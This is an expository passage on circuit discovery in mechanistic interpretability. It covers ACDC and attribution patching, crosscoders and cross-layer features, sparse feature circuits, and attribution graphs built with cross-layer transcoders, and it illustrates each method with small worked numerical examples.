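Suppose τ is 0.1 and two heads send the same information to the output. Cutting the first head's edge raises the divergence by 0.02, because the second head still supplies the information, so ACDC deletes that edge. Cutting the second head's edge now raises the divergence by 0.8, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested the heads in the opposite order, it would have kept the first head's edge instead. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

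*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested ACDC on tasks for which people had already found circuits by hand. One task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which were in the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold τ was very small. On two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC did badly with corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros. When the reader who posted *What is a circuit?* asked how crisp circuits are, someone replied "Generally, not crisp" and pointed to this paper.

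ACDC also needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. If an edge carries the value e on the normal prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, and L is the metric, the edge's score is

(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient is the slope of the metric at the normal value, so the score is the change that would follow if the metric were linear. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges, and the circuit consists of the k edges with the largest absolute scores. This method, edge attribution patching, recovered the human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But its scores matched those of real patching poorly on the one task where Syed and colleagues compared them, with an R² of 0.27. Syed and colleagues admit that the human-found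 circuits used as the answer key are imperfect, which may partly explain the odd result that a rough approximation beat a method based on real patching.

The straight-line estimate fails badly where the metric levels off. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with the edge's value, e, until e reaches 1, then stays flat. If e is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, actually patching the edge would lower the metric by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate gives the edge a score of 0 and the edge is left out of the circuit.

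Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. If five blends give the edge the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the slopes are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is still too small in magnitude, but it isn't zero, so the edge isn't overlooked.

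To compare methods across tasks, the researchers rescaled faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on normal and corrupted prompts. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model on normal prompts and 0 if it does no better than the model on corrupted ones. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, the averaged version matched or beat the plain one. On a subject–verb agreement task, the plain method's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were so disconnected that pruning the dead ends left nothing. But on the indirect-object task, with logit difference as the metric, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

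Current work mostly refines these gradient-based scores. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, follows their development from attribution patching to edge attribution patching and then to integrated gradients. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, compares methods by how faithful their circuits are across a range of sizes, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on MIB, in which entries did well by combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable contributions. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the linear estimate. The indirect-object task remains a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong.

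### How far this is from the 2020 definition

When the nodes are features, drawing a circuit involves some claim about what each feature represents. In a circuit of the components a behaviour depends on, a head is included for its effect on the score. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose the eight backup name movers because each had an effect above 2% once the name movers were removed, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names, one prefers "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

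Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, distinguishes finding the subgraph, which he calls "circuit discovery", from explaining its parts, for which he reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability". He scored the edges of a two-billion-parameter model on 64 kinds of addition problem, sorted by how many digits each number has, and compared the rankings. Problems with a longer first number tended to rely on different edges from problems with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also changed, in some cases by more than 20%, when the two numbers swapped lengths. The link between edges and accuracy is a correlation, but finding it didn't require knowing what any node does.

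The meaning of "edge" has changed as well. In InceptionV1, an edge was a weight, the same for every image. Syed and colleagues describe edges as dependencies between nodes and measure them on particular prompts. Two heads can therefore have a large virtual weight between them but no edge in the circuit. If the earlier head writes the same vector on the normal and corrupted prompts, e′ − e is zero, so patching has no effect, whatever the weights.

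A component circuit therefore has no boundary until someone chooses a dataset, a way of corrupting it, a metric and a threshold. Hanna and colleagues show that even comparing two finished circuits is tricky. Their circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") shared many nodes with their circuit for matching capitals to countries (an overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task, probably because the category circuit is much larger.

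Sun's "soft circuit" scores every edge by the average change in the metric when that edge alone is ablated, so it needs no threshold to separate edges inside the circuit from those outside it. The scores still depend on the dataset and the metric, and because the method tests edges one at a time, it can miss redundant ones.

In their survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start from the 2020 definition and note that later studies generalised the term to connections between the outputs of transformer components. They accept both uses, along with work on single components, and count a study as circuit research if it looks for computational pathways between components or features. This fairly describes how people use the word, but it makes "we found a circuit" a weak claim unless the researchers also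 say what the nodes are.

Researchers have also debated online how significant the difference is. One contrasted a "features" framing, in which nodes can be arbitrary directions, with a "subgraph" framing, in which nodes are components and nobody has to show that they correspond to features. Under the subgraph framing, researchers don't have to say which single feature an attention head represents, which is unclear because a head can write along many directions.

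The reply was that the subgraph framing can include directions too, because one may rewrite the model in any way that leaves its outputs unchanged. An MLP layer, for instance, can be split into two nodes:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

Let f(x) be the part of a layer's output along a direction of interest. If the layer outputs (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), then f(x) is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). A researcher can patch only the remainder. If performance does not drop, the circuit can include just the direction and leave out the rest of the layer.

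The reply is right that the subgraph definition doesn't require nodes to be heads or layers. But the rewriting works for any direction, including meaningless ones, so it doesn't help identify which directions are worth testing. In practice, most circuits of this kind have used whole components as nodes, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* criticises these components as polysemantic and hard to interpret.

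## Features that span several layers

Each node in a component circuit belongs to one layer, and so did each node in the circuits that Olah and colleagues drew in InceptionV1. A feature can belong to several. A cross-layer feature is a single feature that several layers represent or help to compute. This can happen in three ways, and one feature may show more than one of them:

- **Joint computation:** MLP layers close together each compute part of the feature, and the parts add up in the residual stream.
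- **Persistence:** one layer computes the feature, and the stream carries it unchanged through later layers.
- **Drift:** the feature stays active on the same inputs, but the direction that represents it changes from layer to layer.

If a circuit's nodes are features, counting a persistent feature once per layer gives a much bigger graph than counting it only once.

### How neighbouring layers can share a feature

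The MLP in layer 5 reads the residual stream after layer 4 has written to it. If layer 4's update hardly changes what layer 5 reads, the two layers work on nearly the same input and their outputs add together in the stream, much as if they were halves of one wider layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call such layers "almost parallel branches" in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They argue that a network could split one step of a computation between the two, and that this might be quite natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps.

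Superposition could then also span layers. For example, a neuron in layer 4 might fire for Python code and recipes, and a neuron in layer 5 for Python code and contracts.

| Text | Neuron in layer 4 | Neuron in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1 | 1 |
| Recipe | 1 | 0 |
| Contract | 0 | 1 |

The layer 4 neuron alone doesn't distinguish Python code from a recipe, but the two neurons together distinguish all three kinds of text. They therefore represent three features, one of which is spread over both layers. This is called cross-layer superposition. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the term a little differently, for a few sparse features that are active in several layers at once and together encode one concept.

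It is unclear how much capacity a network could gain this way. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) compares two models, one with half as many neurons as the other. The smaller model could make up the difference through cross-layer superposition only if the number of features it represents across layers grew faster than its number of neurons. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), found no published limit on how many features several layers could share. The known limits apply to a single vector of a given width.

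### Same direction or same inputs

Claiming that layers 3 and 7 represent the same feature requires a test of sameness. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used direction as the test. They fitted one dictionary to the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT, an early transformer language model. Each entry has one direction for the whole model, so an entry active in two layers counts as the same feature in both. To see where each entry mattered, they averaged its 1,000 largest activations in each layer and found that these averages changed smoothly with depth.

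One of their entries responds to the word "left" in any sense in layer 0. By layer 2, most of its strongest activations are for the verb, as in "he left his family", and by layer 4 it separates the verb from the other senses almost perfectly. A classifier that used only this entry's layer 4 activation recognised the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, slightly better than a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The example also shows a weakness of the test, because the direction was the same in layers 0 and 4 even though the property it represented had changed.

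Lawson and colleagues applied the same test to newer models, mainly from the Pythia family, by training one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream vectors of every layer. Since the stream preserves what earlier layers write, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many tokens, most latents were active in several layers. On any one token, though, a latent was usually active in just one layer, which varied from token to token. Variation within single tokens made up only about 1 to 10% of a latent's total variance over layers. Translating each layer's vectors into a more similar basis before encoding them changed the results little. They regard drift in the representations as a serious obstacle to finding meaningful variables with sparse autoencoders.

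Lindsey and colleagues changed the test. Their method, the crosscoder, treats features in different layers as the same if they are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions. The two tests can disagree in both directions, as in this example with a two-dimensional stream:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Same direction | Same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text changes direction | French along (1, 0) | French along (0, 1) | two features | one feature |
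| A direction is reused | French along (1, 0) | Legal text along (1, 0) | one feature | two features |

Which test is better depends on the question. If the question is what the network represents, activity on the same inputs seems closer to what people mean by a feature. But a later layer that reads the stream with fixed weights is sensitive to directions, so for that layer the French feature in the first row has moved.

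Identifying a feature by when it is active can also fail, because one crosscoder latent can stand for two different properties if they always occur together in the training text. Lawson and colleagues considered encoding all layers jointly, as a crosscoder does, but rejected it for two other reasons. First, a single set of activations for the whole model can't show in which layers a latent is active. Second, attention brings in information from other positions, so the early and late layers may hold quite different information at the same token, and it isn't obvious that one set of latents should describe both.

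### The crosscoder and its penalty

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads from and reconstructs several layers at once. Let a₁, …, a_L be the activation vectors of the L layers for one token. Each layer l has its own encoder matrix Eₗ and decoder matrix Dₗ, but there is only one list f of latent activations:

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E_L a_L + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

Here âₗ is the reconstruction of layer l, and b and cₗ are learned offsets. Latent i adds its activation fᵢ times a vector dₗᵢ, the i-th column of Dₗ, to the reconstruction of layer l. It can therefore have a different direction in every layer, and its vector can be close to zero in layers where the feature is absent. Training minimises

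Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖dₗᵢ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Each latent's activation is multiplied by the sum of its decoder norms, the lengths of its decoder vectors in all the layers.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, explain why the penalty needs to include the decoder norms. Without them, training could make the penalty ten times smaller by dividing a latent's activation by 10 and multiplying its decoder vectors by 10. The reconstruction would be identical and the code no sparser.

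The choice to add the norms is less obvious. One could instead join a latent's decoder vectors end to end and take the length of the result, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum for two reasons, which can be illustrated with small numbers.

Suppose a crosscoder latent has activation 1 and decoder norms of 3 and 4 in two layers. Summing the norms gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. Two separate autoencoders, each with a latent for its own layer, would have the same total penalty, so the crosscoder's loss is directly comparable with their total loss. Using the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors would instead give the crosscoder a lower penalty of 5.

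The sum also helps reveal which features are specific to a layer. Suppose a latent has a norm of 4 in one layer and 0.1 in another. Under the sum, the small norm adds 0.1 to the penalty, so training will remove it unless it improves the reconstruction. Under the joined length, it adds only about 0.001, because √(4² + 0.1²) is barely more than 4. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joined length has an advantage when neither of these benefits of the sum matters, since it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of latents active across the whole model.

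The basic crosscoder is "acausal", because a latent can read from a late layer and help reconstruct an earlier one. In a "weakly causal" crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and the later ones. Cross-layer transcoders also read from one layer, but predict the outputs of MLP layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) lists another use, in which one crosscoder reconstructs the activations of two models so that researchers can compare them.

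### Thirteen nodes or three

Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how crosscoders might simplify a circuit. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream at layer L. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them with an AND to form feature 3, which is active only when both are present. All three features are still in the stream at layer L+4.

If every layer has its own dictionary, the features need these latents:

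| Layer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | yes | yes | no |
| L+1 | yes | yes | no |
| L+2 | yes | yes | yes |
| L+3 | yes | yes | yes |
| L+4 | yes | yes | yes |

That makes 13 nodes. Most of the arrows between them only represent a feature causing itself one layer later, with four such arrows for feature 1, four for feature 2 and two for feature 3. Only four arrows represent the AND, one from feature 1 and one from feature 2 at each of the two layers that compute it. An ideal crosscoder has three latents and needs two arrows, from feature 1 to feature 3 and from feature 2 to feature 3.

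The crosscoder needs fewer latents for two reasons. Features 1 and 2 persist, so a single latent replaces five copies of each. Feature 3 also persists, but two layers compute it jointly, and a single latent covers both stages of that computation. For example, if features 1 and 2 take the values 0 or 1, layer L+2 could write 0.6 × ReLU(feature 1 + feature 2 − 1) along feature 3's direction, and layer L+3 could write 0.4 times the same ReLU term. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the stream then holds 0.6 of feature 3 after layer L+2 and 1.0 after layer L+3.

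However, the smaller graph doesn't show that two layers jointly produce feature 3, or that disabling only layer L+3 will weaken the feature without removing it. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a related risk. If a latent in layer 10 depends on one that reads from layer 1, a crosscoder lets the researcher "hop back" over the layers between, but the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's actual computation.

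### The 18-layer experiment of 2024

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues published the first results from crosscoders, in a note that they asked readers to treat like a talk at a lab meeting. They trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 sparse autoencoders, one per layer.

For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. It can use one latent where the separate autoencoders need a copy in each layer, which leaves more latents for other features. But it takes more computation to train. Training a crosscoder with 18,000 latents takes as much computation as training 18 autoencoders with 18,000 latents each, or 324,000 latents in total. When the researchers chose the best dictionary size for each compute budget, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation as the separate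 autoencoders to reach the same loss, at least for large budgets.

The advantage was clearest for the model as a whole. For a given reconstruction error, far fewer latents were active in total across the 18 layers, because a persistent feature counts once instead of up to 18 times. Lindsey and colleagues note that grouping the latents of separate autoencoders afterwards could in theory give the same result. In practice this may be hard, partly because autoencoder training is random.

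They also looked for a compromise that would use less compute, in which each latent covers only a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no window size gave most of the benefit for a small fraction of the compute. Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal one for similar performance, but took slightly less compute to train to the same loss.

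The researchers plotted each latent's decoder norm in every layer to see how far the latent extended. For most latents, the norm peaked in one layer. Some norms fell abruptly on either side of the peak, but often the change was gradual, and many latents had substantial norms in most or all layers.

If several layers compute a feature jointly, its norms should rise gradually across them. Lindsey and colleagues caution that a gradual rise doesn't prove cross-layer superposition, since one layer might produce the feature and the next merely amplify it. The AND example shows why the norms can't distinguish these cases. In a second network, layer L+2 again writes 0.6 of feature 3, but layer L+3 doesn't use features 1 and 2. It reads the 0.6 and adds two thirds of that amount, or 0.4. In both networks, the stream holds 0.6 of feature 3 after layer L+2 and 1.0 after layer L+3, so a crosscoder trained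 on the stream would find the same thing in each.

A researcher could tell the two networks apart by hiding features 1 and 2 from layer L+3 while leaving layer L+2's output unchanged. Feature 3 would stop at 0.6 in the network whose layers share the computation, but would still reach 1.0 in the network that amplifies. Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit analysis would be the ideal way to interpret gradual formation, but they didn't do it in this note.

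The directions of the latents were more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but most drifted substantially, even through layers where the norm stayed high. The researchers infer from this drift that the residual stream isn't just passing these features along. The stream's arithmetic supports this inference, because some layer has to add (−1, 1) to move a feature from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

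A change in a feature's direction across a layer doesn't necessarily mean the layer computes anything new. In a separate test, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP layer and on the layer's output. Many latents appeared in both, but each one's two directions were only weakly correlated. The researchers suggest that MLP layers relay many features linearly but write them in a different direction.

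Drift could also appear because a later layer adds a new feature. Suppose the layer adds one along (0, 1) whenever an old feature along (1, 0) is active, so that the stream holds (1, 1). A crosscoder can describe this with one latent whose direction turns by 45 degrees, although the old feature hasn't moved. Some of the drift in the 18-layer model may arise this way, but the decoder directions alone can't show how much.

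### Do the latents use several layers?

Decoder norms measure how much a latent writes to the reconstruction of each layer, but not which layers it reads. In their ICML paper *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured reading and writing separately and concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

Their "norm coherence" is the sum of a latent's decoder norms over all layers, divided by the largest of them. With eight layers it runs from 1, if all the weight is in one layer, to 8, if the norms are equal. Their "functional coherence" has the same form but replaces the norms with the effect of hiding a layer. They set one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and record the average relative change in the latent's activation:

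functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / max(S₁, …, S₈)

where Sₗ is the relative change when layer l is hidden. If hiding layer 5 removes a latent's whole activation and hiding any other layer changes it by 10%, the functional coherence is (1 + 7 × 0.1)/1 = 1.7. The same latent could have equal decoder norms in all eight layers and a norm coherence of 8.

On Pythia-410M, standard crosscoders had an average norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of only about 2. By the latter measure, each latent's activation depends mainly on one or two layers.

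Demou and colleagues trace this to two gaps in the design. A latent's weights in one layer are not tied to its weights in another, and the loss does not discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their fmxcoder addresses both. It builds the encoder and decoder weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors, so changing the weights for one layer also affects others. During training, it also hides each layer with 5% probability for each token and still requires a reconstruction of every layer. A latent that reads only layer 5 cannot respond when that layer is hidden, while one that reads several layers still can.

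They tested this on the residual stream of eight middle layers in four language models, with 16,384 latents each time and about as many parameters as a standard crosscoder. To check whether individual latents matched known properties, they chose the single best latent for each of six classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic. The average F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Separate autoencoder | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no hidden layers | fmxcoder, 5% hidden |
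|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did clearly worse than an ordinary autoencoder on three of the four models, and the fmxcoder did better than both on all four. The fmxcoder also reduced the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 25 to 50%, though the ordinary autoencoder still reconstructed best on Gemma 2.

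Hiding layers roughly doubled functional coherence on Pythia-410M, to about 4, but only when combined with the shared factors, which alone left it at about 2. The latents with high functional coherence tended to respond to meanings, such as US states and cities (6.9) or words of advocacy (7.1), and those with the lowest to digits or closing brackets (1.0). Demou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini sort the latents, and it classified 3 to 13 times as many as having a clear meaning in the fmxcoders as in the standard crosscoders. On Gemma 2 the number rose from 405 to 3,319. They concede that GPT-4o-mini's classifications aren't always reliable, and each main result comes from a single training run.

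The fmxcoder is a better dictionary on these measures, but most of its gain in F1 seems to come from the shared factors rather than from reading more layers. In the table, its F1 scores are highest when no layers are hidden, and functional coherence is then no higher than in a standard crosscoder. Hiding layers lowers the scores by about 5 to 9 points.

Functional coherence measures which layers a latent relies on, but the network may represent or compute the feature in other layers too, so a low value does not show that the feature is confined to one layer. A persistent feature is present in every later layer, so a latent can detect it in one of them and correctly reconstruct it in the others. Every latent in a weakly causal crosscoder works this way, and its functional coherence is exactly 1 by design. A latent can even read a feature that two layers compute jointly at one point in the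 residual stream, because the stream after the second layer contains the complete sum.

The criticism of decoder norms also needs a qualification. Ge and colleagues, whose crosscoders cover 32 stages of a model's training rather than its layers, argue that the norm reflects how strongly a feature is present, because the penalty pushes it towards zero wherever the feature is absent. They checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations. Demou and colleagues' crosscoders limit the number of active latents directly and have no penalty on the norms. Their norms may be more even partly for that reason. Demou and colleagues left other ways of enforcing sparsity to future work, so it isn't known whether the crosscoder of October 2024 would have the same low functional coherence.

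### One feature or a link between two

People also use "cross-layer" for a link between two different features in different layers. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, calls these links "inter-layer interactions" and measures how sparse they are. In a circuit of features, a cross-layer feature is one node and a cross-layer link is an edge.

The two are easy to confuse because the choice of nodes can turn one into the other. In the AND example, per-layer dictionaries give ten links from a feature to its own copy in the next layer. A crosscoder merges each feature's copies into one node, so those links disappear. The links from features 1 and 2 to feature 3 remain in both versions because they join different features. Barez and colleagues present the removal of duplicates as an advantage for circuit analysis, because the graph can skip layers that leave a feature unchanged.

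Features that change slightly between layers are harder to represent in a circuit. In BERT, the entry for "left" responds to every sense of the word in layer 0 and almost only to the verb in layer 4. If this is one feature that develops over several layers, it is a single node, and the step that distinguishes the senses is hidden inside it. If "the word left" and "left as a verb" are two features, that step is an edge between them, and a circuit that omits it is incomplete.

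## Circuits drawn between learned features

A component circuit can show which heads a behaviour depends on, but a single head may do several unrelated jobs. The latents of sparse autoencoders are narrower units. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues used these latents instead of heads as the nodes, and still scored each node by its effect on a behaviour.

### Latents and error terms as nodes

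A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a learned offset and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the sum includes ε, it equals x exactly, and rewriting the activations this way doesn't change the model's output. Marks and colleagues rewrote the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Each latent and each error term at each token position could then be a node.

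They scored the nodes on pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric was the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and they used integrated gradients to estimate how patching each node would affect it. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold, then scored and filtered the edges in a similar way.

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of each model's performance. When the nodes were neurons, it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. This comparison favors the latent circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and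 colleagues tested only the later two thirds of each circuit, since the early latents respond to particular words that differ between the training and test sentences.

The circuits interpreted in detail were smaller. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", the chosen thresholds left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some latents in these circuits detect whether the subject is plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the relative clause and move the number information to that position. This is a sensible algorithm, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it recovers about a fifth of the model's performance.

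The latents were still specific enough to be useful for editing. One classifier was meant to predict people's professions but relied on gender. A person could pick out the latents that tracked gender and remove them, which made the classifier generalise better.

The edges are less satisfactory because the effect of one latent on another through an MLP layer passes through many neurons and their nonlinearities. The strength of the effect therefore depends on the input, and researchers have to approximate it. A transcoder avoids this problem because its latents read the MLP layer's input and write its output directly.

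### Tracing a graph through a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They begin by training the transcoder. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's latents are

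aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

where Eₗ is a learned encoder and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The reconstruction of the layer's MLP output is the sum of what its own latents and all earlier ones write to it:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here Dₖₗ is the decoder from the latents of layer k to the MLP output of layer l. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

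The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs and runs the attention layers as usual. On tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model had the same top prediction about half the time. Errors can compound because each layer's latents are computed from the residual stream, which earlier errors have altered.

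To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. The added error terms guarantee the match, so the match isn't evidence that the latents are right.

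With attention and normalisation fixed, a latent's input is simply a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The nodes of the attribution graph are the active latents, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from latent s to a later latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × Σₗ dₛₗᵀ Jₗ eₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, dₛₗ is the vector that s writes to layer l, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. The matrix Jₗ combines all the linear routes from layer l to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns.

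For example, suppose t is in layer 5 and has the encoder vector (1, 2). Suppose also that all the latents are at the same token position and that nothing in between alters what they write.

- Latent s, in layer 2, has activation 2. It writes along (0.5, 0) to layer 2 and (0, 0.25) to layer 3. Its edge to t is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.
- Latent u, in layer 3, has activation 3 and writes along (0, −0.2) to layer 3. Its edge to t is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2.

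If t has no other inputs, the edges into t add up to 0.8, and t is active if its threshold is lower than that. If s were instead at an earlier position and reached t only through an attention head that copied its output with an attention weight of 0.5, the edge from s to t would be 1.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply these shares along each path from the node to the output and add the results. In the example, s supplies 2/3.2, or 0.625, of the input to t. If t supplies 0.4 of the output token's input, s has an influence of 0.25 through t. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, a threshold they call arbitrary. For one prompt,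 this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a threshold of 95%.

The researchers then group latents by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters here, so they merge the three into one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

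In the last step, the researchers intervene in the original model. They change the activations of a group of latents, write the altered output into the model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and run the remaining layers with attention still fixed. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed, as the graph suggested.

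These tests are weaker than they may appear. With attention fixed, changing one latent is almost certain to affect the latents it has direct edges to, because the edges measure exactly that linear effect. The real test is whether the effects further along the path occur. Ameisen and colleagues also chose the layer range that gave the largest effect, and often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed.

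They also removed each latent in turn on 20 prompts. A latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its effect on that latent in the original model. In another test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged substantially over further layers.

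Two other scores measure how much of a graph comes from uninterpretable error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come directly from error nodes, weighted by how much each node matters. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most, on average over a set of prompts. The table gives figures for individual example graphs of the 18-layer model, made with 10 million latents. The two scores come from one prompt, and the path length (the average number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output) comes from another.

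| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Researchers still use these scores to compare designs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that letting layers share a budget of 360 active latents, instead of fixing the number for each layer, raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Neither score measures whether the latents work the way the original model does.

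### What "circuit" refers to in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues want to explain the original model, but the graph directly describes the local replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a well-known case in which the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "Texas" latent becomes active before the model answers "Austin". The latent belongs to the transcoder, but researchers measure how changing it affects the original model's output. Matching outputs can't show that each readable part of the transcoder corresponds to a part of the original model.

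The replacement model also has weights that don't depend on the prompt. In the numerical example, the vectors of s and t give a weight of 1 between them, and the edge of 2 is this weight times the activation of s. A graph of such weights would be close to the 2020 definition of a circuit, with latents as its features. But many of the largest weights join latents that are never active together, so those weights have no effect in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents active on two-digit addition problems, most of the connections made sense. Their ideal is a set of interpretable units joined by edges that hold for every input, and they acknowledge that an attribution graph holds for only one prompt.

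The paper *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), which describes an open-source library for this method, uses "circuit" in two ways. It calls the full matrix of direct effects a "feature circuit, or attribution graph". Later it explains how a user turns an attribution graph into an interpretable circuit by selecting, grouping and labelling nodes. "Circuit" can therefore refer to either a dense graph or a hand-labelled diagram with a dozen boxes.

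Fixing the attention patterns also removes QK circuits from the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. An induction head would find it by matching the second "Aunt" with the first, which is the central step of the induction circuit from 2021. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could be seen as a regression in such cases.

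An attribution graph is best understood as a circuit in the local replacement model and a hypothesis about the original model. The quality of that hypothesis depends partly on what the transcoder leaves out.

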